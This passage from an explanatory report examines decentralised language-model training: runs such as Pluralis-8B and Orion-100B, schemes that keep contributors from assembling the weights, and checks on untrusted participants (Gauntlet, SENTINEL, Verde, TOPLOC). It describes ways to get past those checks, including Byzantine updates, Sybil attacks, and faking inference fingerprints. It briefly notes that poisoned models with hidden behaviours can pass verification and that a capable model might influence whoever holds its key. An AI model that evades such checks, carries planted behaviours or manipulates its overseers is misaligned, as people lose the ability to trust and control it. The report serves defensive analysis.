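| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 58 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.01 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 5 |

Node0 was Pluralis's first large public run. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that it used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Averaging between copies of a stage often failed, and some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. In response, Pluralis let training continue and averaged some of the weights every five updates to limit how far the copies drifted apart.

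Pluralis-8B was much more stable. Over 40 days it processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of rated computing power, that is 63% of the throughput of a conventional cluster of Nvidia H100s. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 updates, and the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little damage during that period. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure how compression affected the loss.

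Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the newest run, Pluralis-13B, as a systems test. Nodes in different stages now send activations directly to one another instead of through the trainers.

Orion-100B comes from a different company, Macrocosmos. It was trained for two days on 48 single A100 processors in five American data centres, and the run was not open to strangers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model trained about 65% as fast as it would have with the processors side by side. At its rate of 9,000 tokens per second, reaching 20 tokens per weight would take seven years, so a full training run would need far more machines. The company had tried an open run with a 15-billion-weight model in June 2025, but overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

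### Training each block separately

In all these runs, an early layer can't learn until its activations have passed through the rest of the model and the slopes have come back. BlockTrain removes this dependence by giving each block of layers its own task. Toth and Oprisa adapted the idea from an existing method called DiffusionBlocks. A block receives the preceding text and the right answer's list of numbers with random noise added, and has to identify the answer. Different blocks train with different amounts of noise. To produce text, the model starts from noise alone and passes it through the blocks in turn, and each block removes some of the noise.

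During training, nodes working on different blocks therefore exchange no activations or slopes. They send updated weights to a coordinator, which averages the copies of each block. In a test on one processor, a model with about 40 million weights that predicted text one byte at a time reached a loss of 1.359. An ordinary model with the same setup reached about 1.32. A run on six processors in one machine reached 1.385. A shorter run over the internet, with three machines and one block on each, ended at 1.811. The method can learn to predict real text, and its nodes can communicate over the internet, but nobody has yet shown competitive quality over the internet or at a useful size.

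Splitting the model into small blocks lets small machines join, but the blocks learned worse in one set of short runs. With about 12 layers in total, the loss was 2.196 for three blocks and 2.728 for twelve.

The claimed memory saving is doubtful too. Toth and Oprisa compare 0.198 gibibytes of AdamW state per block with 100.54 gibibytes for the full model, a 500-fold difference. But the model they trained has three blocks, which at that size total 0.6 gibibytes, so its saving is about threefold. They also ran untrained models with up to 75.8 billion random weights across several machines, which tested speed and memory but not output quality.

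Some models can be split by expert instead. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them, so different machines can hold different experts. Epoch AI names Learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025) as examples. Ryabinin and colleagues note that this approach works only with certain architectures and needs connections of at least one gigabit per second. Ryabinin also worked on Learning@home.

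### What splitting gains and costs

The main practical gain is that smaller machines can join. Cruz estimates that a Covenant-72B participant's eight B200 processors cost about $50 an hour to rent, while one A100 of the kind used for Orion-100B costs $1.25 an hour. Pluralis-8B accepted graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, although the host computer also needed 80 gigabytes. The model can be larger than any one participant can hold, and nobody needs all the weights to take part. The same arrangement can run a finished model, as the volunteer system Petals does.

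The drawback is that every participant depends on the others. Training runs only as fast as the slowest stage, and if every copy of one stage disappears, the remaining stages are useless until someone restores that stage. Pluralis dealt with this partly by relying on its own machines. For example, only its machines calculated the averages, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled the round for everyone else in the stage.

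Splitting a model also makes contributions harder to check. Covenant-72B's validator could apply a contribution to a complete model and measure whether the loss fell. In a pipeline, the stages before the last produce no text or loss. They output numbers that only the next stage can use, and errors in those numbers affect everything that follows. *SENTINEL* (2026) therefore proposes checking the work at each stage. Node0 checked only that participants were running the right software.

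### Collecting the pieces

A network that survives dropouts has to give newcomers the current weights of whichever stage needs help. Someone can therefore join, save a stage, leave and come back for another. In SWARM, nodes even change stages as part of normal operation. If the network assigns S stages at random, collecting all of them takes an average of

S × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/S)

visits, which is about 11 for five stages and 130 for 32. Running several nodes at once makes it quicker.

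Pluralis-8B shows how easily one participant could collect different stages of a model. It admitted clients from 208 internet addresses, 106 of them more than once. The 330 contributor nodes belonged to 176 operators, so some had more than one. The company's Authorizer assigned the stages, so people couldn't pick the one they wanted, but they could still accumulate different ones. Newcomers could download their stage while in the queue, before they had done any work.

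Someone determined to collect the whole model would still have lacked the first and last stages, which Pluralis chose to run only on its own machines. Judging by the size of the averaging messages, each of the other five stages had about 900 million weights, so together they held roughly half the model.

Pieces saved at different times do not fit together perfectly, because the other stages have changed in the meantime. But weights change slowly, especially late in training when the learning rate is low, and they stop changing once training ends. Someone who gathers the pieces over time can then assemble an exact copy. To prevent this, *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes that the network keep altering the pieces so that old and new ones are incompatible.

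## Keeping participants from assembling the whole model

Economists call a product excludable if its seller can turn away people who haven't paid, as a cinema can. Covenant AI gave up that ability when it released the weights of Covenant-72B, because anyone can now serve the model. Pluralis wants to pay contributors out of what customers spend on using a model, so its scheme works only if nobody can use the model elsewhere.

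That income faces other threats besides a rival data centre. Long points out in *A Third Path* (2025) that someone with a complete set of weights could also store the numbers less precisely, so that the model is cheaper to run, or just use it privately. Withholding the weights protects the income only if customers have a reason to pay for the network's model when they can download others for free.

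*Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long and seven colleagues at Pluralis, measures the protection with an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = computing needed to get an equivalent model by attacking the network ÷ computing needed to train the model from scratch

The ratio is 0 if the weights are free to take and 1 if an attack saves nothing compared with training the model. Long's original definition of a Protocol Model requires a ratio of at least 1. The later paper accepts a much lower ratio because even 0.1 would probably make an attack too expensive for an individual or a small group. That depends on how much the model cost to train. If training costs $100 million, an attack at that ratio would cost $10 million, half of what Prime Intellect had raised by 2025.

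### Scrambling the pieces

To stop anyone from collecting the stages one by one, the Pluralis researchers keep changing them in ways that cancel out across the whole network.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. Together they multiply by V × U. At regular intervals the two stages do the following, which the researchers call morphing:

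1. The first stage generates a random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, the matrix that undoes T, and sends them to the next stage.
2. The first stage replaces V with V × T.
3. The next stage replaces U with T⁻¹ × U.
4. Both stages delete T and T⁻¹.

The output stays the same, because T and T⁻¹ cancel:

V × T × T⁻¹ × U = V × U

The next round uses a new T and leaves the old scrambling in place, so the changes pile up.

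In this example with two-by-two matrices, the first round uses T₁ = [0 1; −1 0] and the second uses T₂ = [0 1; 1 0]. A semicolon separates the rows, so T₁ has 0 and 1 in its top row and −1 and 0 below.

| Moment | V | U | V × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | [1 2; 0 1] | [3 0; 1 1] | [5 2; 1 1] |
| 1 (after T₁) | [−2 1; −1 0] | [−1 −1; 3 0] | [5 2; 1 1] |
| 2 (after T₂) | [1 −2; 0 −1] | [3 0; −1 −1] | [5 2; 1 1] |
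| V from moment 0, U from moment 2 | [1 2; 0 1] | [3 0; −1 −1] | [1 −2; −1 −1] |

Pieces from the same moment always multiply to [5 2; 1 1], but the old V and the new U give a different result. To combine them correctly, a thief would have to multiply the old V by T₁ × T₂, which the paper calls the bridge matrix. Whoever held the second stage at moment 2 received T₂ but joined too late to see T₁.

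If the pieces were only one moment apart, the thief would know the one missing matrix. The network makes newcomers wait two rounds before starting work so that nobody can leave one stage and enter another quickly enough to collect such pieces. With a round every 30 seconds, this takes a minute, which is short compared with the 5.8 hours that successful applicants to Pluralis-8B typically waited to get in, according to Avraham and colleagues.

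In a model 2,048 wide, each T has about four million entries. The researchers mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Both matrices in the example are orthogonal. These matrices keep rounding errors small, and the researchers draw them uniformly at random so that an attacker has no reason to try some before others.

One complication is that each transformer layer normalises its activations, rescaling every token's list of numbers to a standard size. Applying an arbitrary T before this step generally gives a different result from applying it afterwards. For RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, the researchers solve this by adding a matrix that undoes the scrambling when the layer measures the size of each list.

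The other feature turns out to be useful. A transformer layer adds its output to the activations it received. In a morphed model, the boundaries before and after a stage scramble its incoming and outgoing activations differently, so a node can't simply add the two. It needs an extra matrix to convert between them, and this matrix changes whenever either boundary does. The matrix therefore works only with both boundaries as they were at the same moment, and since every stage has one, all the stages have to match at once. Without it, a thief could match stages 1 and 2 on Monday and stages 2 and 3 on Tuesday. The paper calls the scheme without the matrix partial incompatibility and finds that it gives much weaker protection over long periods.

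### The odds of collecting every stage

*Unextractable Protocol Models* also estimates an attacker's chance of collecting a complete model. In these formulas T is a number of time steps, no longer a matrix:

- S is the number of stages.
- R is the number of copies of each stage, so the network has R × S places to fill.
- C is the number of nodes available to fill them, including any that are waiting.
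- A is the number of nodes the attacker controls.
- p is the attacker's share of the nodes, A ÷ C, and therefore the chance that any given place goes to the attacker.
- T is the number of time steps, with one round of morphing in each.

Without morphing, the attacker can collect the stages in any order and take as long as necessary. The chance of holding a particular stage at some point is about pRT, so the chance of getting all S of them is about

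(pRT)^S

With morphing, all the stages must come from within three consecutive steps, since the attacker can bridge one step in either direction from the middle one. The chance for each stage falls to about 3pR. There are T − 2 such windows in T steps, so the chance of success is about

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

One example is a model with 32 stages over a million time steps, which is almost a year at 30 seconds per step. If the network has just enough nodes to fill its places, C is about R × S, and pR is about A ÷ S.

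An attacker with one node has pR = 1/32. Without morphing, pRT is 31,250, and the approximation breaks down because it gives a "probability" far above 1. The exact expression, [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S, puts success at practically 100%, and at 94% after only 200 steps. With morphing, the chance is

999,998 × (3/32)³² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁷

which is negligible. With ten nodes, however, the same formula gives

999,998 × (30/32)³² ≈ 127,000

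This guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. The exact version of the formula gives about 15% if each stage has ten copies, but that is also misleading. Ten nodes can fill at most 30 places in three steps, which is too few for 32 stages, and the waiting period keeps them from moving that quickly. The formulas don't account for this because they treat each place as an independent draw from the pool. The paper justifies this by assuming that the pool is much larger than the number of places, which isn't true here. In a pool ten times larger than the network, ten nodes would have the same tiny chance as the single node above.

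So ten nodes are not enough, but an attacker with more nodes than there are stages is a threat. If the network places 100 nodes at random among 32 stages, there is a 23% chance that they cover every stage. Morphing doesn't help in that case, because all the pieces come from the same moment. With ten copies of each stage, 100 nodes would be nearly a third of the network. With a hundred copies, they would be only 3%. Extra copies make a network faster and more reliable, but they also reduce the share of it that an attacker needs. The paper says the protection depends on the number of copies of each stage, R, staying small, though it expects R to be anywhere from 3 to 100.

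The researchers suggest letting each participant hold places in only one stage. This requires the network to detect Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. If it can't, the main obstacle to one party assembling the whole model is getting enough machines admitted. Cost would be a minor obstacle, since a hundred A100s cost $125 an hour at the price Cruz gives.

The number of stages also matters a great deal. Pluralis-8B had only five stages open to contributors, and ten nodes placed among them at random would cover all five about half the time. For a network of that size, keeping the first and last stages on company machines protected the model much better than morphing would have.

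### Deleting the matrices

The calculation also assumes that participants delete each T after using it. All copies of a stage need the same T so that they can average their weights. With ten copies on each side of a boundary, twenty machines receive each matrix, and nobody can check that all twenty have deleted it. A participant who stays in one stage and keeps a record can bridge a gap of any length at that stage's boundaries. This wouldn't yield the whole model, but it would relax the three-step limit that the formula depends on.

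The paper acknowledges that the scheme's security depends on most participants being honest. Someone who saw the same activations at a boundary on two occasions could also undo the scrambling there, using ordinary algebra to recover the bridge matrix. The researchers consider this impractical, because the same input is very unlikely to return to the same place by chance, and they expect the network to catch anyone who forces a match by sending false activations. The first argument seems weaker once the model is in service, when its weights no longer change and customers choose the inputs. The second requires the network to check its participants' work, and Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora lists defences against hostile participants as "not yet implemented".

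### Tests on small models

Apart from rounding errors, morphing should leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). After 10,000 rounds at 32-bit precision, perplexity had changed by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, which saves memory, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. Their remedy was to keep a high-precision copy on disk, morph that copy, and round it off again each time for use.

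At one round every 30 seconds, 10,000 rounds take only three and a half days. But the errors from orthogonal matrices grow at most in proportion to the number of rounds, so the paper's rough bound on the error in the high-precision copy would be only about 0.01% after a year.

The overhead was modest. For the one-billion-weight model on an Nvidia A100, a round every 30 seconds increased latency by about 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and memory use by 10%. Nearly all the time went into generating random matrices. A single step took 0.05 seconds, under 0.2% of the interval, so the 3% is presumably the total for the steps across all of the model's layers. Separate machines could run those steps at the same time.

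For training, the researchers used three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, and 1.9 billion tokens of web text. Orthogonal morphing made practically no difference to the final loss:

| Model | Ordinary training | With morphing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.16 | 3.17 |

Morphing every 100 updates added 1.6% to the training time. Matrices that stretched some directions very slightly more than others did no harm, but more uneven stretching raised the loss of GPT-2 XL to 4.48 and 5.13.

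These runs used an optimiser called Muon instead of AdamW. When a boundary changes, a node has to convert the optimiser's records of past gradients to the new arrangement. It can do this with Muon, which keeps a running average of the gradients. AdamW also keeps an average of the squared gradients, which the node can't convert because squaring removes the signs.

### The cost of repairing mismatched pieces

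Someone with a full set of mismatched pieces could try to repair them by further training. To measure how much computing this would take, the researchers took a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, treated every layer as a separate stage, and combined layers from different moments in training. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch. For a perplexity of 17, the figure was about 80%.

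The attack therefore saves some of the work, but not most of it. This is a good result by the paper's standard, though a ratio of 0.6 does not meet Long's original definition.

The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from one repair method, the usual kind of fine-tuning, while the true excludability ratio depends on the method that needs the least compute. A method designed around the known structure of the mismatch might need less. The published results are also for models in which many boundaries didn't match. An attacker who had collected most of the stages at the same moment would have fewer boundaries to repair. The researchers found that such models responded best to gentler training, closer to ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't report how much compute it took.

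The 60% is also a share of a fairly small training run, because a model trained from scratch needs fewer than 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 20 on this web text. In one version of the experiment, the pieces came from Meta's Llama model, which Meta had trained on a much wider range of material. The 60% is not a share of that original training, and perplexity on one collection of web text doesn't measure how many of the model's other abilities survived.

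### From simulation to a real network

Each of these experiments was a simulation on a single machine. They did not test side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through the time a computation takes or the traces it leaves in a processor's cache. They also did not measure what happens when nodes drop out halfway through a round or receive a new matrix late.

Pluralis does not appear to have used morphing in its public runs, although *Unextractable Protocol Models* came out at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, months before Pluralis-8B. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, which morphing can't handle, and Pluralis doesn't list the paper among the research behind Agora. In their introduction, Avraham and colleagues mention morphing as the way to ensure that "the weights can never be extracted from a node at all", but they are describing a plan for Agora rather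 than a feature of the run.

Morphing may be hard to combine with the activation compression used in Pluralis-8B, because the compression relies on fixed starting values that every node can look up, whereas morphing requires that nobody have a fixed reference to compare the scrambled numbers with. Combining them may still be possible, but the experiments did not include it.

Morphing would not have kept the model from Pluralis itself, because the company had nodes in every stage at all times and so held pieces that fit together. It also saved checkpoints every 500 updates. The probability formulas assume an outsider placed at random by the network, so they don't apply to whoever controls placement. Anyone who claims that a network's model can't be extracted therefore also has to show who controls admission.

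### Copying a model through its outputs

A customer can also copy a model by collecting a large number of its answers and training a second model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. Morphing doesn't hinder this because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The copy has different weights but may do much the same job. *Unextractable Protocol Models* treats distillation as a separate problem and doesn't test it. It cites a 2024 study in which Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of a commercial language model just by sending it queries.

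*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an unfinished draft on internet standards, warns that protecting the weight files is not enough. It also lists the model's internal representations as something to protect, along with detailed outputs if someone can request them repeatedly. A split network exposes more than an ordinary paid service because each participant in a pipeline has to see the activations that pass through its stage, while customers of a paid service see only the answers.

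In Pluralis's design, the copier would have to buy credentials, so the contributors would earn something from the copying, but they would then have to compete with the copy. A company can look for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of queries and close their accounts. This is harder when people can resell single-use credentials and nobody knows who the final buyer is.

### Enclaves, secret sharing and encryption

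With morphing, each participant can still read the stage it holds. Other methods hide even that, at a price:

| Method | Who could still get the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Morphing | Anyone who holds every stage at nearly the same time | About 3% more latency and 10% more memory, in simulation |
| Secure enclaves | Anyone who breaks the hardware protection or obtains the key | Suitable processors |
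| Secret sharing | Enough shareholders acting together | Messages throughout every layer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the key | A great deal more computation |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. NEAR AI, a company developing a decentralised AI service based on enclaves, proposes to publish a model's weights in encrypted form. Only an enclave could decrypt them, and it would run the model only after receiving proof of payment. The customer would also receive proof of which model had run. This would keep people who haven't paid from using the model without splitting it up, so in principle each node could hold a complete copy and still be unable to use it outside the enclave.

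NEAR AI says that enclaves slow a model down less than encryption does, and that the slowdown shrinks as models get bigger. It has a product to promote, but the claim is plausible because the processor works on unencrypted numbers inside the enclave. The bigger drawback is that participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever decides which enclaves receive the key. The machines also sit in the homes and offices of the people the enclave is meant to keep out. NEAR AI accepts that side-channel attacks are possible and calls them "an addressable problem".

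Secret sharing splits each weight into random-looking parts. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7, held by two parties, neither of whom can tell what the weight is. If the input is 3, one party computes 36 and the other −21, and the sum is 15, the same as 3 × 5. The parties don't need to communicate until they add their results. But activations reveal a lot about the weights, so the parties need to hide the activations too, and they have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers.

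This is a serious problem over the internet, because a transformer layer involves at least six such multiplications in sequence. If a message takes 40 milliseconds, which is half the longest round trip that Pluralis-8B accepted, a model with 32 layers spends almost 8 seconds waiting for messages for each token it produces. The parties could avoid most of the delay by putting their machines in the same data centre, but then the network would no longer be spread out. They also have to trust one another not to combine their shares.

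Homomorphic encryption lets a machine add or multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The answer is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. In principle, strangers could do all the work on a model without learning anything about its weights. In practice, the method is still far too slow for large models. NEAR AI, which offers an alternative, describes "massive overhead" despite recent improvements. The Pluralis researchers, who also offer an alternative, reject cryptographic methods because they require too much computation at scale.

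In 2017, Andrew Trask proposed using homomorphic encryption to separate training from control, and demonstrated the idea with a toy program. Untrusted machines would train an encrypted network whose predictions would also be encrypted, and a person with the key would decide which ones to decrypt. Of all these schemes, this comes closest to a model that many people can train and none of them can use, but it gives the keyholder complete control over the model's use. Encryption doesn't change what the model has learned, and a very capable model might still influence the keyholder through the predictions they decrypt.

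## Checking the work of participants nobody vouches for

Hiding the weights from participants does not ensure that their work is correct. To collect rewards they haven't earned, participants can submit random numbers or old results, copy an update that someone else has uploaded, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. For inference, they can run a smaller model than agreed, or cut answers short because longer ones take more computation. Honest participants also do harm if their machine is faulty or their copy of the model is out of date. A few participants may want to wreck the training run, or to poison the model by teaching it a hidden behaviour while everything else looks normal.

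A check may show that a participant did some work, that the work followed the prescribed recipe, or that the resulting model is safe. A participant can do a lot of computation on the wrong data, or follow the recipe exactly on text that somebody has tampered with. Most of the methods below check only the first two.

### Scoring an update by its effect

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had already tried out Gauntlet, Covenant-72B's scoring system, on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Gauntlet doesn't verify the computation at all, but scores an update by its effect on the validator's own copy of the model:

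LossScore = loss before the update − loss after a scaled-down version of it

The validator measures both losses on the same small, random batch of text. It scales the update down because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many, and applying it at full size often makes the loss worse.

A copied update would also get a good LossScore. To catch copying, the system assigns each participant its own text in every round, and the validator computes a second LossScore on that text. Training should help most on the text that the participant has just used. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.005 on the assigned text and by 0.003 on random text. The validator records +1. If somebody copied an update that came from other text, the two improvements are about equal, so the validator records +1 and −1 equally often. It keeps a running average:

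μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

γ sets how slowly old results fade. For an honest participant μ rises above zero, and for a copier it stays near zero. The final score is μ multiplied by a rating, so a copier earns little however good the copied work was.

The rating is necessary because LossScores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant who does the same thing each time. Participants' rankings vary less. In the first run, the validator could test only five participants per round, so it ranked those five and updated their ratings with OpenSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games.

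It also ran checks that took little compute on many more participants, testing whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few sampled weights matched the validator's copy. Each failure multiplied μ by 0.75, so five in a row removed about three quarters of it. Rewards grew with the square of the score, which discourages people from splitting their machines among several identities. Only the 15 highest scorers counted in the average, all with equal weight.

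After 20,000 rounds, the model scored within about half a point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. That is a good result for unvetted participants, although they may have processed up to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The open network learned faster per round during the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suspect that participants were using extra data or adjusting their settings to lower the loss immediately. Gauntlet rewards updates that do this, so a reward is weak evidence that a participant followed the recipe, and such updates are not always the best for the finished model.

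The Gauntlet paper acknowledges that a participant may do harm the LossScore doesn't detect, or may send a single enormous update before the validator has had time to lower that participant's score.

### Why one bad update can capture an average

Suppose 20 participants are updating a weight. Nineteen want to change it by 0.1, and the other wants the average change to be −5. The attacker sends

20 × (−5) − 19 × 0.1 = −101.9

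and the average comes out at exactly −5. Researchers call participants who may send anything at all "Byzantine", and Long cites a 2017 result by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear average can withstand them. Giving participants different weights doesn't help, as long as the attacker's is above zero, because a bad update can be as large as its sender likes.

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of each participant's update. The first Gauntlet run scaled every update to the same length. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median length, which one extreme value barely changes. An attacker among 20 participants then has roughly a twentieth of the influence. In simulations for the first run, equal scaling did not slow learning when all participants were honest.

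Other rules, such as Krum, compare the updates and exclude those far from the rest. According to Long, excluding outliers slows training, and later researchers devised attacks that get past several such rules. Slow links make the comparison harder. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that honest nodes' pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to one another, so an unusual direction is weak evidence of cheating. An attacker who sends updates of normal length, each slightly wrong in the same way, may go unnoticed for a long time.

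### Watching the traffic in a split model

Gauntlet's test would not work on most stages of a pipeline because they produce no loss of their own. *SENTINEL*, by researchers at Pluralis, instead places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients passing through it and compares every new message with that average in four ways, for example by counting how many numbers have changed sign. If a message differs much more than recent honest ones did, the verifier records a violation. A participant is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme deviation, while 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

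The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of each of 16 stages. Two of the eight workers in every stage were malicious. The table gives the loss after 5,000 steps for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Zeros instead of activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
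| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Noise added to activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% |
| Random numbers instead of slopes | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Signs flipped on 1% of the slopes | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The method stopped every attack that would have ruined the model. *SENTINEL* argues that the attacks it misses do little damage, because an attacker has to stay close to normal behaviour to escape detection. That is broadly right, but the last attack raised the loss by about 4.5%. By comparison, eight-node DiLoCo raised the loss by only 3.9% even for the smallest model in the experiments by Charles and colleagues.

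The verifiers also wrongly flagged honest workers. When three in eight workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, about one in six of those flagged was honest. With a 4-billion-weight model and 176 workers, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

All this depends on generous assumptions. The verifiers must be honest, and so must the workers in the first and last stages and most of the workers in every other stage. The first 1,000 of the 5,000 steps also used only honest workers, so that the verifiers could learn what normal traffic looks like. An open network would need a trusted group to run those early steps.

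### Redoing a sample of the work, with a deposit at stake

A more direct check is to repeat some of the work and compare the results. Repeating all of it would double the computation, so Long uses spot checks and requires participants to put down a deposit. Taking the deposit from a participant who cheats is called slashing.

The deposit can be worked out from four numbers. Let r be the pay for a job, c the cost of doing it, K the deposit and q the share of jobs that the network checks. An honest participant earns r − c. A cheat who does nothing has no costs, keeps the pay with probability 1 − q, and loses the deposit with probability q. Honesty pays better when

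r − c > (1 − q)r − qK

which simplifies to

q(r + K) > c

Take a job that pays $120 and costs $100 to do. If the network checks 5% of jobs, r + K must exceed $2,000, so the deposit must exceed $1,880. Fewer checks require a much larger deposit:

| Share of jobs checked | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $9,880 |
| 5% | $1,880 |
| 20% | $380 |
| 50% | $80 |

The calculation assumes that checks always detect bad work. If they detect it only half the time, the deposit must exceed $3,880 at a 5% checking rate. The calculation also assumes a separate deposit for each job. If someone submits 50 fake jobs against a single deposit of $1,880, and a failed check cancels the pay for that job but not the others, they can expect to make about $4,000, compared with $1,000 for 50 honest jobs.

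High deposits keep out people who own a suitable computer but have no money to lock up, as Long acknowledges. They also do little against someone who wants to cause damage and accepts the loss. At a 5% checking rate, a harmful update has a 95% chance of getting through. If preparing it costs as much as honest work, the attacker loses an average of about $80 per attempt at the minimum deposit, which is cheap sabotage. (Long sees a possible use for this weakness, as a way to derail a dangerous run.)

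### Why honest machines disagree

Spot checks are harder because two honest participants often get different numbers from the same calculation. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they divide a sum among thousands of small units, and different models of chip divide it differently.

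A checker can accept results that are close enough, but participants can then cheat within the tolerance. Proof-of-learning, an early method from 2021, had this problem. Trainers saved checkpoints, and a verifier repeated the parts of the run in which the weights had moved furthest, assuming that honest training moves them in small steps. A 2023 paper's title calls proof-of-learning "Currently More Broken Than You Think". *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) says that the method lacks rigorous guarantees and that other researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on it.

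A related method tests whether a checkpoint has partly memorised the text it was supposedly just trained on. Gauntlet relies on much the same effect when it compares assigned and random text. Arun and colleagues, who work at Gensyn, consider both of the older methods suitable only for low-value work, and perhaps not even for that. Yet *SoK*, a survey of blockchain AI projects by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), lists Gensyn as relying on proof-of-learning, so such labels are a poor guide to what a network uses now.

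### Settling disputes and proving results

Verde, Gensyn's alternative, gives the same job to at least two trainers and investigates only if their answers differ. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data that change if the data change at all. With two trainers, the procedure is:

1. Both trainers do the job and send a hash of the result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
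2. If they differ, each trainer sends the hashes of its saved checkpoints. A referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree. The trainers repeat only the stretch after it, saving more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
3. They send hashes for each operation within that step, such as multiplying two matrices, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
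4. The referee checks that operation, repeating it if necessary, and rejects the trainer who got it wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers repeat 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the original work, or just over 5%. If at least one trainer is honest, the client is guaranteed to get the correct result.

The hashes of honest trainers have to match exactly, so Gensyn wrote software called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, training a model with one billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 processor and 374% longer on an older T4. Two trainers on A100s therefore need about 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) as much computing as one unchecked run.

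The version of Verde that Arun and colleagues tested used 32-bit numbers and a single processor for each trainer. Covenant-72B's participants each spread the model over at least eight processors, so Verde would need further work before a run like that could use it. Verde also fails if all the trainers on a job collude. If a network picks two trainers at random and one party secretly controls 30% of the pool, that party gets both places about 9% of the time. It can then submit the same false result twice without causing a dispute.

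Long would prefer compact cryptographic proofs, which don't need an honest second trainer because it is practically impossible to produce a valid proof of a false result. But Arun and colleagues estimate that making such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. For a tiny model with 125 million weights, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

### Fingerprints of inference

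Checking inference is easier than checking training, and inference is most of what outside contributors do in reinforcement learning. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's method. Every 32 tokens while the model generates an answer, the contributor's machine takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes their positions and values in a 258-byte fingerprint. The validator later runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint.

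The validator can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, whereas the contributor had to generate them one at a time, so checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it. The method uses the largest activations because rounding errors mostly affect small ones.

Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a separate exponent that gives the rough size. The validator rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much. In tests with several kinds of chip and software, honest answers had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while answers from a different model had at least 125. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches.

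Ong and colleagues report 0.26 milliseconds of extra work per token for a model with 13 billion weights. A cryptographic system called zkLLM needs 986 seconds per token, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.

The method has a serious loophole, because a contributor can have a small model write the answer and then run the large model over it once to produce the correct fingerprint. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, addressed this by also checking the probability that the large model assigned to each token. An answer from the small model contains too many tokens that the large one would rarely have produced. They also checked that answers had not stopped at an implausible point, and used a fixed formula to assign problems so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones.

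This system worked in a live run, where making the fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute, and the network slashed and expelled anyone whose file failed. However, Ong and colleagues say that the fingerprints can barely distinguish 16-bit from 8-bit arithmetic, and that slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes may go undetected.

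### Poisoning a model that passes the checks

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that, contrary to Long's argument, public data and methods would not remove the risk of poisoned models altogether, since publishing them doesn't reveal what each participant actually did.

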